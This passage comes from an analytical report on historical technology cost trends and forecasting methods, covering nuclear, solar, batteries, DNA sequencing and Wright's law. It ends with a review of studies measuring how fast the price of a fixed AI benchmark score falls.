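In South Korea, by contrast, Lovering and colleagues found that the overnight cost fell by about half between the first reactor, begun in 1971, and those begun in the late 2000s. One utility built the same designs repeatedly, often in pairs on the same site. Lovering and colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

In a 2017 reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that the Korean figures came from the industry and that no outside body had audited them. Confidence in the industry's records had already fallen in 2012 and 2013, when investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

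They also objected that overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up when construction is delayed. Suppose a plant costs $4,000 per kilowatt overnight and its owner borrows at 8% a year, spending the money evenly over the construction period. With interest, the plant costs about $4,900 per kilowatt if construction takes five years and about $6,600 if it takes 12, but the overnight cost is the same in both cases. On the other hand, interest rates vary between countries and decades for reasons unrelated to reactors, so a measure that includes them is a worse guide to whether builders are learning.

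The two sides agree on the direction of costs in the United States and France but disagree about whether costs elsewhere must follow the same path. The answer depends heavily on how much one trusts the Korean data.

Stricter safety regulation, especially after Three Mile Island, explains at best part of the American increase, though it is the usual explanation. Costs had already doubled or tripled for reactors begun in the early 1970s. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase.

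The effects of regulation and complexity on the cost of building nuclear plants are hard to separate. If a new rule changes the design halfway through construction, workers wait for new drawings, and their wages for that time appear in the accounts as poor productivity. The increase in construction costs has also lasted. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate.

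### Solar panels and batteries

The price of solar modules fell by roughly 10% a year for decades, then stopped falling around 2004. Germany and other countries had begun to subsidise solar power, and producers could not meet the resulting demand for polysilicon, the material used to make most modules. By 2008 a kilogram for immediate delivery cost more than $400, up from about $30 a few years earlier. New polysilicon plants then opened just as the financial crisis reduced demand. Module prices fell so fast that by about 2012 they had returned to their earlier trend.

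Solar module prices rose again in 2021, on a smaller scale, increasing by roughly a quarter when polysilicon became scarce. By 2024, the glut that followed had pushed prices below their level before the increase.

Some buyers were still bound by contracts from the first shortage long after it had ended. The German panel maker SolarWorld had agreed to buy polysilicon at a fixed price for years ahead, but stopped buying when the market price collapsed. In 2016 an American court ordered its subsidiary to pay the supplier, Hemlock Semiconductor, $793 million. Companies that sign long contracts for memory chips today could face the same risk if those contracts fix a minimum price as well as a maximum.

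The average price of battery packs fell every year after BloombergNEF's survey began in 2010, until it rose by 7% in real terms in 2022, to $151 per kilowatt-hour. The price of lithium carbonate, a main ingredient, had risen from less than $10,000 a tonne in 2020 to about $80,000. Mining companies responded by producing more, lithium became cheap again, and the pack price fell by 14% in 2023.

### DNA sequencing

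The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks what its sequencing centres spend to read a human genome. The cost fell 35% a year, from $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007. It then fell 21-fold in 12 months, to about $340,000 in October 2008, which is faster than the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye report for AI. By October 2011 it was $7,700.

The sudden drop came because the centres switched from machines that read at most a few hundred fragments of DNA at a time to machines that read millions of short fragments at once. A computer then pieces the sequence together. The Institute's figures began to reflect the new machines in January 2008.

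The centres could make this switch only once. From October 2011 to May 2022 the cost of sequencing a genome fell by 22% a year to $525, a slower decline than before the new machines arrived. A forecast for 2022 would have been badly wrong whether it extended the trend of 2007 to 2011, which implied about a hundredth of a cent per genome, or the trend of 2001 to 2007, which implied about $14,000.

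Market power may have contributed to the slowdown, because one company, Illumina, sold most of the machines and the chemicals they use. When it tried to buy a smaller rival, Pacific Biosciences, the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of trying to protect a monopoly, and the two companies abandoned the deal in January 2020. In 2022, Illumina announced machines that could read a genome for about $200, and a new competitor, Ultima Genomics, promised to do it for $100. The timing suggests that competition mattered, but new technology reached the market at the same time, as it did in cloud computing in 2014.

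The Institute's figures cover labour, chemicals and equipment but leave out most of the work of interpreting a genome. That work has become cheaper much more slowly, so a hospital's total cost for a diagnosis fell by far less than the cost of sequencing.

### Home broadband

Transit became much cheaper for American internet providers in the 2000s, but their own customers saved very little. *Evidence of a Modest Price Decline in US Broadband Services* (Greenstein and McDevitt, 2011) examined about 1,500 contracts from 2004 to 2009 and found that prices fell only modestly, even after adjusting for quality.

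Transit is a small part of the cost of home internet. Most of the money goes on the cable to each house, the workers who maintain it and customer service. Many households also had only two wired providers to choose from, the cable company and the telephone company. A second cable along the same street costs nearly as much as the first, which largely explains why there were so few providers. The effects of limited competition and high cable costs on prices are therefore hard to separate.

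Whether broadband prices stalled depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a household paid $40 a month for 5 Mbps in 2005 and pays $75 for 300 Mbps today. The bill has nearly doubled, while the price per megabit has fallen 32-fold. A family that uses the extra speed benefits from some of that fall. If the provider has withdrawn the cheap, slow plan, a pensioner who only reads email pays more for speed they don't use.

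### How long the breaks lasted

The table lists the cases by their main cause. Rates are yearly falls unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Earlier rate | Break | Afterwards | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Rose 40% | 2004 | Rose 2–3% | Physical limit |
| Transistor, newest chips | 20–30% | About 2011, disputed | Close to flat | Physical limit, complexity |
| Disk storage | 30–40% | 2010 | 14% | Physical limit |
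| DRAM | 36% | About 2010 | 12–15% | Physical limit |
| US household electricity | 4% | About 1970 | Rose, then roughly flat | Physical limit, fuel prices |
| Solar modules | 10% | 2004 and 2021 | Recovered within years | Scarce input |
| Battery packs | Fell every year | 2022 | Recovered in a year | Scarce input |
| US nuclear reactors | Fell steeply | Late 1960s | Rose severalfold | Complexity, regulation |
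| US home broadband | No long decline | – | Modest fall to 2009 | Market power, local networks |
| DRAM and flash | 12–15% (DRAM) | Late 2025 | Rose more than fourfold in a year | Demand outran supply |
| DNA sequencing | 82% | 2011 | 22% | End of a one-time switch |

Interruptions caused by a scarce input ended soonest, because high prices pay for new mines and factories. They lasted about one to eight years, counting the time solar modules took to return to their old trend. The disk shortage after the Thai floods also ended this way, after about two years. New capacity is also the remedy for the 2026 memory shortage, although demand for memory is still growing, which was not true of disks in 2011.

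Physical limits slowed price declines for much longer, but rarely stopped them. Disks and DRAM kept getting cheaper, though at less than half the old rate, because engineers found other, more expensive ways to improve them. Electricity is the main exception. Its price stayed up because the remaining costs were fuel, construction and wires, none of which tended strongly to fall.

Market power is the least predictable cause because it keeps prices up even when costs fall. The savings can build up for years and then reach customers soon after a rival appears, as happened with overseas calls, or they can never reach customers, as with journal subscriptions.

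Nuclear construction is the only case in which the cost of the product itself kept rising for decades. A reactor is largely a building that workers put together on site, under rules that can change before they finish. None of the mass-produced goods in the table had a similar rise in cost, even when their improvement slowed sharply.

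## How well past cost trends predict later costs

The prices of disk storage and DNA sequencing both departed abruptly from their trends. A list of such cases cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out the prices that kept following their trends. Researchers have measured how well trends persist by backtesting, which means picking a past date, making a forecast using only earlier data, comparing it with what happened next, and repeating this for many dates and technologies. Their results suggest that cost trends persist well enough to be useful, but that a forecast from a short record can be wrong by a large factor.

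### Moore's law and Wright's law

As a rule for costs, Moore's law says that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

*c* = *c*₀ × e^(−*μt*)

Here *c*₀ is the cost at the start, *t* is the number of years since then and *μ* is the log rate.

Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. It says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

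*c* = *c*₀ × (*z*/*z*₀)^(−*w*)

Here *z* is cumulative production and *z*₀ is its value at the start. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so if *w* is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling.

If cumulative production grows at a constant log rate *r*, then *z*/*z*₀ equals e^(*rt*), and Wright's law becomes *c* = *c*₀ × e^(−*wrt*). This is Moore's law with *μ* = *wr*, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. While production grows at a constant rate, the two rules predict the same costs, so cost data alone are not enough to distinguish them.

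Suppose a product's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production grows 2.5-fold a year. That is 1.32 doublings a year (log₂ 2.5), so each year's cost is 0.8^1.32, or about 0.745, times the previous year's, a fall of about 26%. Fitting Moore's law to the costs without production data would give the same 26%.

The two forecasts differ once growth slows. Suppose output has grown 2.5-fold annually for a long period, then stays level for five years. At the start of those five years, everything made so far equals one and two-thirds years of output at the current rate. Five more years bring the total to six and two-thirds, which is four times as much, or two doublings. Wright's law therefore predicts a fall of 36% over the five years, while Moore's law predicts five more annual falls of 26%, or 77% in total.

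*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates costs and production separately for 51 technologies and finds that Sahal's relation holds well for most of them. The table converts four of the paper's results into percentages.

| | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Fall in cost per doubling | Yearly fall implied by Wright's law | Actual yearly fall |
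|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 79% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| DRAM | 89% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Solar modules | 37% | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 5% | 3% | 4% |

Annual production often fluctuates, but cumulative production tends to grow at a steady rate because a running total smooths out the fluctuations.

### A contest between six rules

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared how well six rules predicted the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 consecutive years of data on production and inflation-adjusted costs. The six rules were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, Goddard's rule that cost depends only on annual output, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's rules, and William Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's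 laws.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons. Nordhaus's model, which combines Wright's and Moore's laws, fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When time and production rise together, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects on cost, so small quirks in the data can change how much of the fall is attributed to each.

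Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Wright's law did slightly better than the other rules, but this lead is less useful than it looks because its forecasts were given the actual later production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which would add further errors.

Nagy and colleagues also extended Moore's law from data ending in 2009 to forecast the cost of household solar electricity. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five. They put the cost at industrial scale at two-thirds of the household figure, or 4 cents in 2020. The International Renewable Energy Agency's figures for new large plants imply about 6 cents that year in 2025 money, or roughly 4 cents in 2010 money.

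Nagy and colleagues' solar forecast was almost exactly right, even though prices were above their trend when the data ended. They had extended the average trend line instead of starting from the latest price, which in effect predicted that prices would return to the trend, as they did. The same method would have done badly for disk storage, which did not return to its trend after 2010.

### How forecast errors grow

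Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start each forecast from the latest price. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln *c*(next year) = ln *c*(this year) − *μ* + shock

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly fall. The shock is whatever else changes the cost that year, such as a shortage or an unusually good invention. Its standard deviation, *K*, is the yearly volatility. Each shock shifts all later costs, so after a bad year they stay higher than they would have been. On average across the data tested, this method forecast costs more accurately than a fitted trend line, especially over short periods.

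A forecast made this way can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate over the forecast period, and the forecaster has estimated the drift from a limited number of past years. If the shocks are independent of each other, the expected squared error *τ* years ahead, from a record of *m* yearly changes, is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from shocks during the forecast period. The *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift, which carries into every year of the forecast. A longer record shrinks the second term but not the first.

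The typical error of a five-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes is √(5 + 25/20) = 2.5 times the yearly volatility. If the forecast is based on only five yearly changes, the typical error rises to √(5 + 25/5), or about 3.2 times the volatility.

Those figures assume that the forecaster knows the true volatility. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate it from the record, and five calm years can make a technology look much steadier than it is. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The typical error is then 2.6 times the estimated volatility with 20 changes and 4.5 times with five.

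They tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used five yearly changes at a time to make every forecast of up to 20 years that the records allowed, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, and shrank when each forecast used more yearly changes, up to 16, the most they tried in detail. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

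Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to correlation between shocks, meaning that a good year tends to follow another good year. Allowing for this raises the two typical errors to about 3.5 and 5.7 times the estimated volatility, although their formula is only approximate for a record as short as five changes. They chose the strength of the correlation to match the actual errors, so the match in average size does not independently support the model. The fact that a single value worked at nearly all 20 horizons is better evidence. Estimates from the individual price series gave a weaker correlation.

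The next table applies the simpler formula, which assumes independent shocks, to the volatilities that Farmer and Lafond measured. A 1.6-fold error means that the actual cost is typically either 1.6 times the forecast or the forecast divided by 1.6.

| | Yearly fall | Yearly volatility | Five-year error from 20 changes | Five-year error from 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVC plastic | 7% | 0.06 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
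| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.8-fold | 2.1-fold |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 2.6-fold | 3.3-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 8-fold | 14-fold |

Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises roughly in proportion to the rate of improvement, and they knew of no reason to expect this in advance.

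The solar forecast in "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" turned out too cautious. A module cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the paper predicted that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. That implies about 25 cents in 2025. High-efficiency modules in Europe sold for about 15 cents that year, or roughly 11 cents in 2013 money. The difference is about one standard deviation by the paper's formula, which is an unremarkable error.

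### What a short record can support

AI price records are only a few years long. Three yearly changes contain too little information about how much a price tends to vary, so the correction for unknown volatility divides by zero and the expected squared error is infinite.

Monthly prices give a much better estimate of volatility than yearly prices do, but they barely improve the estimate of the trend. In the random-walk model, the estimated trend is the total change in log price divided by the length of the record, so for a record of a given length it depends only on the first and last prices. A forecaster with three years of monthly prices is therefore almost as unsure of the yearly trend as one with three yearly changes.

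Suppose a price has fallen by 40% a year for three years, which is close to Zhu's estimate for AI. Other technologies that improved at that speed had a yearly volatility of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. With a volatility of 0.35, the typical error five years ahead is 0.35 × √(5 + 25/3), or 1.28 in logarithms, which is a factor of 3.6. The central forecast is that the price will fall to 8% of today's level. On the formula's assumptions, it has about a two-in-three chance of ending up between 2% and 28%. The 95% range runs from less than 1% of today's price to just below today's price. Correlated shocks would widen it.

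This calculation uses the volatility of other technologies' costs because AI's own record is too short to estimate it. But none of the 53 technologies fell in cost at a rate comparable to 13-fold a year. The fastest, DNA sequencing, fell about 2.3-fold a year, which is a log rate of 0.84, compared with 2.56 for a 13-fold fall.

A short cost record can still support short-range forecasts. Over one year, error in the estimated trend adds little to the uncertainty from ordinary shocks, so a forecast based on three yearly changes, with volatility estimated from other data, is not much less accurate than one based on 20. The gap grows with the horizon, and at ten years the typical error with three changes is nearly 1.7 times as large as with 20.

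### Forecasts of energy costs

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues backtested a version of Wright's law with random shocks on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. At regular intervals in each record, they fitted the rule to earlier data and forecast later costs, using the amount of each technology actually built later. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the range meant to include 95% of outcomes. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were also wider.

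Way and colleagues also examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010–2020 from the large models that inform international climate policy. On average, the models projected that the cost of building a solar system would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of 6% or more. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. By 2020 it was about 20% of its 2010 level, compared with 77% in the average projection. They think limits built into the models were an important cause of the error. Many models set a minimum cost, and real costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

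The comparison is tilted toward Wright's law, because the backtests used the actual growth of solar power while the climate models projected it. But a simple Wright's law forecast published in 2010, without data on later growth, still came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models' projections did.

The cost of solar electricity fell 15% a year from 2015 to 2020. If that rate had continued, solar electricity in 2025 would have cost 44% of what it did in 2020, but it cost 73%, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have been too low by a factor of about 1.7, close to the typical error for solar modules in the table above.

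Forecast ranges become very wide over longer periods. Way and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that solar electricity will cost between about $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world switches quickly to clean energy.

### Which technologies enter the databases

The backtests draw on records that researchers had already collected, often to study products that were getting cheaper. Products that failed early rarely leave long cost records. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably have a strong sample bias. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) list biased data selection among the practices that have made energy forecasts unreliable.

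Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They applied this test to each complete record, including the years they later treated as unknown when testing their forecasts. A technology whose cost fell for six years and then climbed back would probably have been removed, even though a forecaster would want to know about such reversals.

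They answer that they set out to study technologies that were improving. Someone forecasting the cost of solar modules already knows that solar is not like crude oil. Way and colleagues agree. They say that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs, and they use Wright's law mainly for technologies with a long record of improvement and a different model for fossil fuels. This is a good defence for solar power, which has been getting cheaper since the 1950s. It is weaker for a technology whose costs have fallen for only three years, because nobody knows yet whether it is one of the technologies that keep improving.

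Farmer and Lafond also repeated their test 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and found that the errors grew with the forecast horizon in much the same way. This shows that the result did not depend on a few odd records. The test cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole database, because every random half comes from the same selected set.

Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, but this does not necessarily make forecasting look easier than it is, because products whose costs hardly change are easy to predict. Nagy and colleagues, who did not require a technology to have improved, found that cane sugar, one of the 13, was among the easiest to forecast.

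The studies are also not fully independent of each other. They share much of their data, and J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford, co-authored all of them.

### Trend breaks in the sample

The 6,391 forecasts may contain few trend breaks, because they come from only 53 technologies and they overlap. One break can affect dozens of forecasts. Only nine of the records are long enough for a 20-year forecast.

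Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of their records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the price of the oil and gas used to make plastics and many other chemicals. Another five years of data would probably have included many more breaks in trend.

Farmer and Lafond reply that their data include several clear breaks, and that the measured errors already reflect them. They also found little evidence that extreme shocks were more common than their model allows. At horizons of more than 11 years, however, costs tended to be higher than forecast. They caution that few records are long enough to test this, but one would expect this pattern if cost declines tend to slow as a technology ages.

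Between 2010 and 2014, a sevenfold gap opened between disk prices and their old trend, which gives a rough test of how well the formula handles a break in trend. With the volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for disks and a record of about 20 years, the simpler formula gives a typical four-year error of twofold. By that measure, the actual error was nearly three standard deviations, which should happen in fewer than one in a hundred forecasts. When the formula allows for correlated shocks, the error was about two standard deviations, which is unusual but not extraordinary. The simpler formula therefore makes a break like this look much rarer than it probably is.

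### Whether production lowers cost

Wright's law can support a policy recommendation only if making more of a product causes its cost to fall. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* sets out the usual reasoning. Companies gain experience by making a product, then use that experience to make improvements that lower its cost. If this is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

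The same data would appear if falling costs raised production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Research that would have happened anyway can also cause both. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that a rule based only on production attributes all the gains from research to production. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), William Nordhaus similarly argued in 2014 that estimates of learning are generally too high when they ignore innovation from outside the industry.

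Neoprene, a synthetic rubber, shows how misleading the estimates can be. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, its cumulative production grew by only 1.5% a year, a rate at which doubling takes 46 years, while its cost fell by 2% a year. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives a cost reduction of 63% per doubling of production, but the record covers just 13 years, far too short for production to double at that rate. General progress in the chemical industry explains the falling cost more plausibly than exceptionally fast learning from making neoprene. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) goes further, listing as a known fact about technological change that the amount of effort in a field has little influence on its rate of progress.

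The best evidence on the other side comes from American military production in the Second World War. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found that experience and general technological progress contributed about equally to lowering costs. The armed forces ordered aircraft and ships because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. Production also rose and then fell, which makes it possible to separate its effect from that of time, according to INET Oxford, where part of the research team works. Wartime factories may have learned unusually fast, or had unusually little reason to control costs, so the even split may not apply elsewhere.

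If it did apply to the earlier example, production would account for half of the 26% yearly fall (in logarithms) and the passage of time for the other half. Each doubling of production would lower the cost by about 11% instead of 20%. If output levelled off for five years, the cost would fall by 62%, compared with 36% under Wright's law alone and 77% under Moore's law alone.

Nordhaus's combined rule failed in the backtests, which shows how hard it is to estimate this split from one technology's record. It is harder still for a new technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) warns that analysts can measure the fall in cost per doubling for young technologies only with great uncertainty, if at all. With AI, they would also have to decide what counts as production, because the numbers of tokens, finished tasks and computations may grow at different rates.

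## The cheapest way to reach a fixed AI benchmark score

Most estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper track a threshold price, the lowest price for a fixed score on a benchmark. Three main studies have used this approach or a similar one. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from about 5-fold to 900-fold, mostly because the studies use different scores, models and months.

### Building one trend

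Epoch AI published the first of these studies in March 2025. One of its trends starts with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. Of the later models that scored at least 33%, Epoch AI kept only those cheaper than every earlier one. This left six prices in the trend. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example, met the threshold in March 2024 but was excluded because it cost $30 and a $15 model had already met it.

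| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these prices falls about 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone would give about 27-fold, but the line is steeper because most of the fall came in the middle of the period. The price dropped 46-fold between February and May 2024, then hardly changed for the rest of the year. (Google in fact cut Gemini 1.5 Flash to 13 cents only in August, so the drop was a little less sudden than the table suggests.)

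Each GPQA Diamond question has four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25%. The 40-fold figure therefore applies to the price of scoring only slightly above chance.

### From 9-fold to 900-fold

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for six benchmarks, which cover science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation. It treated each new record score on a benchmark as another threshold. In half of the resulting trends, the price fell by more than 50-fold a year. The declines ranged from 9-fold a year for coding at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo in mid-2023 to 900-fold a year for the 53% that GPT-4o scored on GPQA Diamond in May 2024.

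The 900-fold annual figure is extrapolated from four models released over seven months, during which the price fell about 63-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The last and cheapest of the four was Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, which scored exactly 53%. Epoch AI found that its GPQA Diamond scores differed from those of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and tracks their prices, by an average of 2.9 percentage points for the same model. Another test of Phi 4 could therefore easily have put it below the threshold. Without Phi 4, the next models to qualify are DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same calculation gives about 150-fold a year.

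Phi 4 is also the last model in nine of the study's 21 trends. Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic text, much of it written by larger models. This is a form of distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can match the larger model on exam questions but do much worse elsewhere. In Microsoft's technical report, Phi 4 scored higher than GPT-4o on graduate-level science, but only 3% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where GPT-4o scored 39%. Someone who used GPT-4o to look up facts could not have got the 63-fold saving by switching to Phi 4, because it would not have done the job.

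Test questions can also leak. Epoch AI warns that developers may accidentally train on benchmark questions or use what they know about a test to guide training. It says the second practice seems to have become more common since 2024. If a cheap model reaches a threshold this way, the price of reaching the threshold falls even though the price of the underlying ability has not. Zhu found that excluding benchmarks with signs of leaked questions changed his price index but barely changed the ranking of models.

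The fastest price declines all began after January 2024. When Epoch AI excluded earlier prices, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, which it took as a sign of a recent acceleration. It also cautioned that such rates might not last.

### Counting the tokens

Epoch AI's first study left out reasoning models because they use so many tokens. Gundlach and colleagues included them by calculating the cost of running the whole test at the lowest token prices then available. They recovered the prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

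Their main estimate does not fit a separate line for each threshold. It uses one regression for each benchmark:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)) + β₂*t* + ε

Here *Y* is the share of questions the model gets right, *t* is time in years and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a constant score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The formula for the score stretches the scale near its ends because the last few percentage points usually take far more computation. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the formula's result, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

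For the main sample, Gundlach and colleagues removed any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer looking for value would rarely choose it. The table shows the yearly fall in price for the remaining models, with a 90% confidence range, and for all models.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% range | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
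| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

They summarise the results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The estimate for fixing software bugs, the closest of the three tests to paid work, is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all. Prices fell more slowly across all models, probably because developers also design models for speed or for abilities that these tests do not measure.

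Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found a slower fall than Epoch AI:

- They count tokens, and newer models use more of them.
- Their prices start in April 2024, so they miss the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.
- They include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Token use clearly matters when the sample includes reasoning models, but it matters less for the older models in Epoch AI's study. For six of its trends, Epoch AI also calculated the cost of running the whole test, which fell at rates similar to token prices. The largest gap was between declines of 200-fold and 400-fold a year. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. The number of models probably explains a good deal, given how much one model changed the 900-fold figure.

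The regression also averages the price decline across easy and hard scores. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI's thresholds were all records when a model first reached them, so its study gave more weight to hard scores, whose prices fall fastest.

The choice of test can affect the measured rate of price decline as much as the method does. Erol and others, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the expected cost of getting one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

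### The 13-fold estimate

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It measures cost per question instead of per token, so it can include reasoning models. Roodman and Bye put the fall at 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

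Roodman and Bye's best-known example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model reached it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. (Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but the release date they give is that of the smaller o3-mini.) At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months, so this decline was exceptionally fast.

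TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) gives the study's main GPQA threshold as 81.25%. This may be equivalent to a threshold of 75% after correcting for guessing. A model that could answer 75% of the questions and guessed the rest would get a quarter of the remaining 25% right, for a total of 81.25%.

Some of the trends were very uneven. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost changed little between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026. A study that ended in the spring would have found almost no recent drop in cost on that test. According to *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publisher 爱范儿, Epoch AI cautions that three years of data are too few to establish every trend.

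The 13-fold estimate is fairly close to the 5- to 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found. It is within their range for competition mathematics and slightly above their range for GPQA Diamond, but unlike theirs, it covers most of 2026. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, gives a higher estimate. It uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task and finds that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

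In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok draws on the study, which he credits to Emberson and Roodman. He argues that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than it appears, because the developers' own models are quickly getting cheaper at any given level of performance. The GPT-5.6 Luna example supports his argument. But in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered the best value for most low and middle scores on GPQA Diamond, while closed models did so mainly for the highest scores.

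### Why the fall slows with age

The 13-fold figure is an average over new and old capabilities. Roodman and Bye report that when a model first reaches a level of performance, the price of that performance falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

The table compares three price paths for a hypothetical job that costs $1,000 on the day a model can first do it. In the middle column, the log rate falls linearly from the 75-fold pace to the 4.7-fold pace over two years and then stays there.

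| | Steady 13-fold | Slowing from 75-fold to 4.7-fold | Steady 75-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $77 | $27 | $13 |
| After 2 years | $5.92 | $2.86 | $0.18 |
| After 3 years | $0.46 | $0.61 | Less than 1 cent |

Over two years the price falls 169-fold at the steady average rate and about 350-fold on the slowing path. The price is lower on the slowing path for about the first two years and eight months, and higher after that. Extending the early pace causes a larger error. A forecaster who expected the price of a new capability to keep falling at its early pace of 75-fold a year would predict a price after two years that was 16 times too low.

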